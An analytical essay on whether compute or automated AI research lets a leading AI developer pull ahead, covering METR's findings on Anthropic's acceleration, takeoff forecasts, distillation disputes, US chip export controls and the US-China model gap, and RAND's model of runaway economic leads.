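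Davidson also argues that progress depends on experiments rather than on compute itself, and that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A skeptic can object that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that these need more compute as the models grow. But then progress should have slowed over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, and it didn't.

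A third argument is that the ceilings are too low. Davidson thinks that unlimited brilliant researchers could surely speed up progress more than tenfold, by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early and improving every part of the software. If so, most of the economists' estimates of r are too low. Davidson's best guess is that r is between −0.2 and 0. This argument is the least secure, because it rests on conversations with AI researchers about a situation nobody has seen.

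Bottlenecks are still possible under this guess. Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. As the earlier table shows, the pace of progress is nearly the same for r = −0.2 and r = 0 when labor has grown tenfold, but differs threefold when labor has grown a thousandfold. Limited compute might therefore have little effect at the start of an explosion but still stop it later.

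Some evidence also suggests that important algorithmic advances take a lot of compute to find. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that compute and the length of tasks AI can complete have both grown exponentially since 2019. In their model, spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so a slowdown in compute slows progress both directly and by slowing algorithmic improvement. The model assumes that a software-only explosion can't happen, so it isn't evidence against one. Some algorithms may also show their advantage only at a larger scale, in which case a developer with a fixed stock of chips would never discover them. Compute grew throughout the past decade, so nobody has seen how fast algorithms improve when it stays flat.

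### What AI can do in a research laboratory

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

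The growth rate is more reliable than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put the 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Equal multiples of task length also aren't equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

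Models do worse when the work takes judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a research direction is more like designing these tests than fixing a program.

Developers' internal data also give lower numbers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measured how well agents do in the company's own research. Udinmwen reports that they completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. A 46% success rate puts the half-success horizon at roughly two to four hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

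Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at a stricter 80% success rate. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to read the METR trend as a forecast of when AI will do months of research alone. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI speeds up research now, since an agent that fails half the time still saves work if checking its results is quick.

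*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether labor can replace compute. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them so that differences in programming skill wouldn't affect the result. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. AI models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

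On these tasks, better research judgment replaced more than half of the compute. This supports Davidson's claim that smarter researchers need fewer experiments, but it doesn't show that the same saving is possible on experiments near the scale of the largest models, which are the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second specification.

### Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed

In 2026 Anthropic let METR study from the inside how much AI speeds up the whole company, which tests of single tasks can't show. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks holding around fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

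On the main measure, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined capability index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers'.

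METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It also judged that faster growth in training compute can't explain the change, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Outsiders can't check either judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR reported seeing no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the redactions also cover its analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders would need that analysis to estimate r.

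The index also consists mostly of tasks with clear goals. Epoch AI found in its own data that progress has accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, which lets developers train models automatically. Research as a whole may have sped up less than the scores.

The result is still evidence about the production function, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses it to estimate the increase in research labor. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute, and training compute has kept growing at its old rate. For overall progress to double, software must therefore have improved two to three times as fast as before. With r = 0 and equal weights, that takes four to nine times the research labor. Because ideas have also become harder to find, Cotra estimates that the figure today is about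 ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

If labor is up twelvefold and compute is on its old trend, the formula gives a pace of 2.6 times at r = −0.4, 3.0 times at r = −0.2 and 3.5 times at r = 0. The data are too rough to distinguish between these values. But an elasticity of substitution near zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second specification, would have allowed almost no speed-up, and at r = −1 the pace could at most double. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also concludes that the doubling rules out the strongest bottleneck views, though compute could still become a limit a bit later. The inference is weaker if progress sped up partly because new training methods made improvements easier to find.

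### Forecasts of a takeoff in 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will automate AI research using a model that estimates how much effective compute each milestone requires. The first milestone is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the group used to base its estimate of this requirement on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon full automation would take.

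In August 2026 the group added two other methods, one based on revenue and another, which it prefers, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second method assumes that the speed-up minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate. If AI makes programmers twice as fast now, they will be three times as fast after one doubling, five times after two and nine times after three.

A later milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave this a 50% chance before 2029. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027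 unless developers deliberately slow down.

This is a large change to base on one report about one company, especially when most of the evidence is secret. The group published quickly and warned that its modeling might contain errors. Davidson also expects full automation much sooner than before, but now thinks it only moderately more likely that progress will then keep accelerating. Even without that acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

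### Who gains from automated research

Whether more compute or better AI researchers would help a developer more in the race depends on the elasticity. Suppose one developer has twice today's research compute and ten times today's labor. Its rival automated research first, so it has a hundred times today's labor but only today's compute. The table gives each developer's pace, again with a = 0.5.

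| r | Elasticity | Developer with more compute | Developer with more labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 3.3× | 2.0× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9× | 3.9× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 4.2× | 6.0× |
| 0 | 1 | 4.5× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.2× | 30× |

If compute and labor are strong complements, the developer with more compute progresses faster even though its rival has ten times the labor. The first developer to automate its research can pull ahead with half the chips if compute and labor are substitutes. The two developers progress at the same rate when r = −0.4, the factory estimate. In Davidson's preferred range, the developer with more labor is ahead, but it needed a tenfold labor advantage.

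Actual compute gaps are smaller. OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. If that ratio also held for research compute and OpenAI had ten times today's labor, Anthropic would need 1.5 times OpenAI's labor to keep up at r = 0, and about 3.3 times at r = −0.4. If OpenAI had a hundred times today's labor, Anthropic would still need 1.5 times OpenAI's labor at r = 0, but more than a thousand times at r = −0.4. So if labor and compute are complements, a compute advantage gets harder to offset with labor as automation proceeds.

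More compute helps even when researchers can substitute for experiments, because AI researchers also run on chips. A developer that doubles both its experiments and its number of AI researchers doubles its pace at any value of r. The developer that automates research first can therefore progress faster than a rival with more chips only while its AI researchers are much better. How long that lasts depends on how soon the rival can build or copy equally good models.

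## How developers with less compute keep up

A developer with less compute can avoid repeating some of the leader's work by using ideas the leader found first, building on models other companies have released, or training on the output of the leader's models. How well these shortcuts work largely determines how long a lead lasts.

### What followers can copy

Ideas are the easiest thing to copy. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning was the most valuable idea of those years. Epoch AI found that the top score on its combined capability index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months after o1-mini, in January 2025, even though OpenAI had hidden its models' full reasoning from users.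 R1 scored 139 on the index, slightly above o1-mini's 137.

Researchers also take what they know to new companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. They can't legally take code, but they remember which experiments failed, and that can save a new company a lot of compute. The effect is hard to measure because companies don't disclose which ideas people brought from earlier jobs.

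Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or further train these open-weight models, and the developer can't withdraw them. Leaders benefit too, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Fewer of the best models may be open in future. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models to themselves. But two months later, the Chinese developer Moonshot announced an open-weight flagship, Kimi K3.

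Distillation lets a developer copy a stronger model's behavior without learning how it was built. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, selects the best answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's models.

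A follower pays only once for each answer it gets from a stronger model and can reuse that answer to train every later model. It still needs enough compute for its own training, and it can't copy all of the stronger model's abilities through distillation. The Shanghai researchers also warned that developers who rely too much on distillation will depend on other people's breakthroughs.

### Cheaper training helps the leader too

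Followers also gain just by waiting. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the relationship between money and performance with a short formula:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer invests in training compute, f_h converts that money into a number of calculations, and f_a converts the calculations into the model's performance, p. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so the same money buys more performance every year.

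Improvements in compute efficiency have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget achieves higher performance, which also helps the leader. Capabilities therefore spread, but the developer that invests most still reaches each new one first.

Efficiency improvements help developers with less compute catch up, but similar improvements also help the leaders. GPT-4 scored about 126 on Epoch AI's index in March 2023. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 145 in November 2025 with a fifth of GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 had already scored 150 in August 2025 with roughly three times GPT-4's compute.

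The efficiency trends that Pilz and colleagues cite can be used to roughly convert a gap in compute into a delay in months. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for image classification every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months. If budgets stay constant, a developer that spends half as much as the leader therefore stays about six and a half months behind. The delay is shorter if both developers are also adding compute quickly. The table assumes that all developers learn new techniques at the same time.

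| Leader's compute relative to the follower's | Lag with constant budgets | Lag if both triple their compute every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 7 months | 4 months |
| 5× | 15 months | 10 months |
| 11× | 23 months | 14 months |
| 15× | 26 months | 16 months |

The lag stays the same as long as the compute ratio does, so cheaper training alone never lets the follower catch up. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders have often increased their spending faster than everyone else and developed techniques they kept secret, both of which would lengthen the lag. Followers catch up when performance reaches a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer gives a noticeable advantage.

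GPT-5 used about 15 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which by this arithmetic should put Moonshot 16 months or more behind. But Kimi K2 Thinking matched a score that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached only seven months earlier. The estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative, and algorithms may improve faster for language models than for image classification, but the shorter lag suggests that Moonshot did much more than wait for training to get cheaper.

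### Using the leader's model to build the next one

Once AI does most AI research, leads could get shorter, because a follower may be able to skip even more of the leader's work. Suppose a leader builds one model, uses it to build a second, and uses the second to build a third, which it sells to the public. A rival can then use the third model to build a fourth. Because the rival didn't pay for the first two, it has more money left for the fourth and might even finish before the leader does.

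Anthropic reports that Chinese developers already use American models to speed up their own research. But a rival that does this still needs compute for its experiments. Under the research formula with r = 0 and equal weights on researchers and compute, a rival with the same AI researchers as the leader but half the research compute progresses at 71% of the leader's pace, and one with a tenth of the compute progresses at 32%. The rival also has to pay the leader for every hour it uses the leader's model, unless it steals the model's weights.

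A leader can restrict access to its best model by using it only for its own research and selling a weaker one, selling narrow products made with it, or limiting how much each customer may use. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected partners. Other customers had to use its Opus models until June, when Fable 5 replaced Opus 4.8 as the company's flagship, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled that quarter, so holding back a model for two months doesn't seem to have cost it much.

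Holding a new model back for a year would be much more expensive than a shorter delay. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. A leader that sold only year-old models would be charging for models worse than those customers could download. Its main rivals are closer behind than the open models, so they would probably take those customers even sooner. A leader can therefore keep a model to itself for about as long as it is ahead of the next-best seller. After that, it starts losing the revenue that pays for its compute.

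Anthropic, for example, spent more than half of its revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If it had lost half of its sales to rivals, the rest wouldn't have covered its compute bill. A leader might accept such a loss if investors believed its internal research would soon be worth far more than its sales. Without their support, the secrecy that protects the research loop would weaken the revenue loop.

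### First place keeps changing hands

If a small lead reinforced itself quickly, one developer should have stayed in first place. The table shows which developers took first place on Epoch AI's index among publicly available models, starting with OpenAI's o1.

| Date | Developer | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI | o1 | 143 |
| March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145 |
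| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 147 |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154 |
| February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 157 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158 |
| By November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | a new record |

First place changed hands at least seven times in 20 months. Many of the margins are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the exact order of leaders isn't reliable. For example, an earlier version of the index put GPT-5.2 below Gemini 3 Pro, so in that version OpenAI regained first place only in February 2026, with GPT-5.3 Codex, and held it for two weeks. But no version of the index shows a leader steadily widening its lead.

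The three companies that took turns in the lead were the three with the most compute. In May 2026, the top four developers by compute ranked in the same order by the quality of their best public model.

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Best public model in May 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
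| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | 996,000 | Muse Spark | 155.1 |

Four developers would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, and the middle two are practically tied. The differences in capability are also small. OpenAI had 1.75 times as much compute as Meta but was only 4 points ahead, which is less than four months of progress at 14 points a year. Six months later Anthropic was in first place. Total compute seems to be a good guide to which companies compete at the top, but not to which of them leads in a given month.

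The compute used to train a single model predicts even less about how well it performs. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that xAI used more than seven times as much training compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Grok 4 came out a month earlier, in July 2025, and scored 147 to GPT-5's 150.

More models and developers also now score close to the leader. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studied 422 models from 59 organizations on LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth shrank by 66%. One reason could be that the top developers each released several models, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold.

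In categories such as mathematics and creative writing, developers improved most where they were furthest behind. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in the next release. Usage also became less concentrated on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models. The effective number of developers there rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

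LM Arena probably exaggerates how much models have converged. Voters can't easily tell two very good answers apart, so models may get similar ratings even if they differ on harder work. But Epoch AI's index, which uses graded tasks instead of votes, also shows several developers close together. OpenRouter's data is also limited, because it carries only a small part of the world's AI use.

### The United States has more chips and China has more electricity

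American developers have similar amounts of compute, so the contest between the United States and China is a better test of what happens when one side has far more. Not counting smuggled and rented chips, China had only about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the American government restricts sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

Chinese chip companies are far from replacing what these export controls block. Anthropic cites an analysis, based on company plans, that projects Huawei's output will have 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period. If Nvidia's tripled, for example, Huawei's would grow by half.

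Chinese manufacturers can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, and they can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Still, Epoch AI found that by early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI compute, at least when measured by the chips' rated speed. This was partly because Nvidia's official exports to China had paused.

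China has the advantage in electricity. Anthropic lists "abundant and cheap energy" among Chinese developers' strengths, while American developers wait years for new grid connections. Epoch AI's comparison of the two grids implies that China generates about twice as much electricity on average as the United States.

Chinese developers can use only a little of China's advantage in electricity while they are short of chips. China's share of the world's compute, plus the median estimate of smuggled chips, comes to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI ran about that many on 1.9 GW. Even if Chinese data centers needed twice as much power for the same work, they would use about 4 GW, or a third of 1% of China's average generation. Plentiful electricity lets China run less efficient chips, but it doesn't make up for having too few of them. It would matter much more if Huawei greatly increased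 chip production, because China could probably connect new data centers faster than the United States.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, a smaller gap than you would expect from the difference in compute. The table includes results from CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing center, and from AISI, its British counterpart. The AISI figures come from Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026). The last row is an internal estimate by DeepSeek's researchers, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

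| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests, as read by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | about 2 months |
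| AISI, mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed models in hacking skills | 4–7 months |
| DeepSeek researchers, October 2026 | DeepSeek and the American frontier | about 3–6 months |

The rows about open-weight models belong here because the best of those models are Chinese.

The largest disagreement is about DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. On one public mathematics test, DeepSeek scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. But on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. Developers can prepare for public tests, so private ones are usually more informative. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the result, but it chose its tests before seeing the scores.

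Even with a single set of scores, the lag depends on how one converts points into months. Epoch AI's four-month gap between open and closed models equaled about 8 points, which would take about seven months at the usual 14 points a year. The figures differ because top scores rise in jumps, so an open model that barely beats an old record counts as having caught up to the date just before the next jump.

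Percentages are even harder to interpret. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of around 3% and called it the lowest on record. Even a 3% gap is nearly 5 points on Epoch AI's index, or about four months.

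The gap also varies with the task. In July 2026, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in LM Arena's test of web design code, Axios reported. But it ranked third, behind those two models, on the broader index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's software into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It was still clearly better than the best open-weight model of the month before, which got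 to step 11.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation could help explain this uneven performance. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects the hacking results to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model. Public versions of American models have safeguards against dangerous requests, so they may give few hacking answers to copy. But Moonshot may simply have used less compute to train for these tasks.

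Anthropic says Chinese developers have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. According to The News International, the company said in September 2026 that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation (training one model on another's answers) by campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. American authorities made similar accusations that month. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems.

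The two governments had discussed distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, AsiaOne reported. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. An American official said Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

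DeepSeek's researchers estimated internally that their lag would grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if they lost all access to American models' answers. By that estimate, distillation removes between a third and two-thirds of the lag DeepSeek would otherwise have, and is perhaps the main reason the gap is so small. But even without distillation, DeepSeek would be only nine months behind with a small fraction of the leaders' compute. The estimate comes from a second-hand report about one company, so it deserves only moderate weight.

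American developers have become better at blocking distillation. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that their safeguards helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which had been planned for November 2026. Moonshot has found a way around the safeguards, at least for now. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it began distilling those companies' models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. One developer's safeguards therefore do little to stop distillation unless the other developers with strong models have them too.

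### A new limit on rented chips

Until November 2026, American export law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for Kimi K3.

A rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to close this route. Companies now need a license to supply American chips to a data center outside the United States if the site provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s would take five to six months to complete a training run the size of Kimi K2 Thinking's. The chips would be unavailable for experiments during that time, and current flagship models are much larger.

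Moonshot has already canceled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These predictions came from anonymous sources in the rule's first week, before it was clear how strictly officials would enforce it.

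In late November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, or weights, and said that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. No independent test has settled that claim, but a shortage of compute gives developers a strong reason to look for such improvements.

The rule may also help American developers get compute. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% after the end of October. Falling share prices and tighter credit could also have caused the drop, but any capacity Chinese developers give up is available to their rivals.

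### Anthropic's case for a lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that closing both routes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. More compute lets a developer run more experiments and find better algorithms, which get more out of all its compute. AI that does research speeds up this process. Anthropic wrote that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and from there into a durable lead.

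The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing. China doesn't get the abilities American models reach in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States has left the loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. They are slightly worse, but their low price and wide use partly make up for it.

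Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first version. Chinese open-weight models compete with its products at lower prices, and the policies it recommends would weaken those competitors. This is a reason to check the argument, but not to dismiss it.

The size of the predicted lead is plausible. Anthropic cites a study estimating that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By the rough conversion above, that gives a lead of 14 to 23 months if the follower has no shortcuts. But the conversion involves no compounding, so a constant compute advantage produces a constant lead. Only a lead that kept growing while the advantage stayed constant would show that compute was compounding in the way Anthropic describes.

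So far the gap hasn't grown as it would if an early lead compounded. China's share of the world's compute has fallen over time, yet its models have stayed about seven months behind on average since 2023. AISI found that the gap in hacking skills shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Anthropic argues that smuggling, rented chips and distillation hid the effect. That may be right, but then the record up to November 2026 contains no direct evidence that the lead compounds.

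Chinese developers' predictions imply a shorter lag than most of Anthropic's range. DeepSeek's researchers expected a lag of nine months without distillation. If developers released flagships every twelve months instead of every six, their newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, adding three months to the lag. The total would be about a year, the bottom of Anthropic's range. It could be longer if less compute also makes each new model worse, or shorter if the two estimates partly count the same delay. A two-year lead would be well beyond the largest gap Epoch AI has recorded since 2023, which was 14 months.

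Several companies would share even a two-year American lead over China. Export controls don't stop OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from renting the same chips, hiring one another's staff or studying one another's products. Weaker Chinese competition could make all three richer without widening the gaps between them.

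## When a lead grows and when it fades: a model with numbers

Copying shrinks a lead, while revenue, compute and automated research can widen it. Sytsma's model for RAND uses three equations to compare the strength of these effects. It has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, in a future where AI can do any job a person can. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback keeps widening its lead and the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time.

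### Three gaps that affect one another

The technology gap, Δx, is how much more the leader gets out of each unit of labor, human or AI. The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more labor the leader has per person, counting AI workers. The hardware gap, Δh, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. It is 0 when the blocs are level, 0.69 when the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 when the leader has a hundred times as much. Doubling the gap squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after one doubling, 16-fold after two and 256-fold after three.

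The equations give the change in each gap per year:

Change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

Change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (Δz − Δh, or zero if that is negative)

Change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

The first term in each equation (φ, ξ or ψ) is a head start that fades after some months. The λ terms describe how each gap's size affects its own growth. If λx is negative, the follower catches up by learning from the leader, and at −0.14 the technology gap halves in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI speeds up the leader's own research and the gap widens by itself, as in an intelligence explosion. Sytsma assumes that λz and λh are always negative, because followers also adopt AI and build hardware.

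The remaining terms link the gaps. β measures what the leader learns from using AI on a larger scale. It multiplies the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps, since a bloc can learn only from AI that it has the hardware to run. ρ measures the effect of better technology on deployment, and μ measures the effect of extra income on hardware. If capital moves quickly to productive uses, the income gap Δy equals Δx + Δz, or Δx + Δh when hardware limits deployment. In a second version of the model, capital builds up slowly, which mainly delays the income gap.

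The τ term is the penalty for running short of hardware. It is zero when the hardware gap is at least as large as the deployment gap. When the deployment gap is larger, the leader is trying to run more AI than its extra hardware supports, and the shortage holds deployment back. With τ at 0.4, a deployment gap of 0.6 and a hardware gap of 0.5, the penalty is 0.04 a year.

### The deployment loop

A lead can grow without limit even if the follower is good at copying. When hardware is plentiful, better technology leads to more use, and more use leads to better technology. This loop overcomes copying if:

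β × ρ > λx × λz

The right side is positive when both λs are negative. In RAND's illustrative "stable gap" case, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and both λs are −0.15. The left side is then 0.08 and the right side is 0.0225, so the lead would grow if the leader always had enough hardware.

The leader wouldn't have enough hardware for long, because with these values the deployment gap grows faster than the hardware gap until the penalty sets in. The deployment loop therefore tends to stop itself, which helps explain why only two of Sytsma's 4,000 simulations produced a hundredfold income gap through this loop alone.

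### The hardware-reinvestment loop

Once hardware limits deployment, the leader has to buy more of it to deploy more AI. Extra income pays for hardware, the leader learns from the AI it runs on that hardware, and better technology brings in more income. With fast-moving capital and a negative λx, this loop makes the lead run away if:

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

μ also appears on the right because hardware raises income directly, and that income pays for more hardware. This slows the rate at which the hardware gap closes. If μ were as large as that rate, the right side would be zero, and any learning from deployment would be enough to make the lead grow.

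In the "stable gap" case, μ is 0.05 and λh is −0.15. The left side is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 and the right side is −0.15 × −0.10 = 0.015, so the lead doesn't run away. Copying is faster in the "development flywheel" case, where λx and λh are both −0.2, but β is 0.9 and μ is 0.1. The left side is then 0.09 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead runs away. The table adds a third case, "scaling wall", in which leads fade quickly. The table's last column comes from solving the equations with hardware in short supply.

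| RAND's case | β × μ | λx × (λh + μ) | Left side ÷ right side | Logarithmic gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.0005 | 0.06 | 0.01 | halves every 3 years |
| Stable gap | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.67 | halves every 32 years |
| Development flywheel | 0.09 | 0.02 | 4.5 | doubles every 4.5 years |

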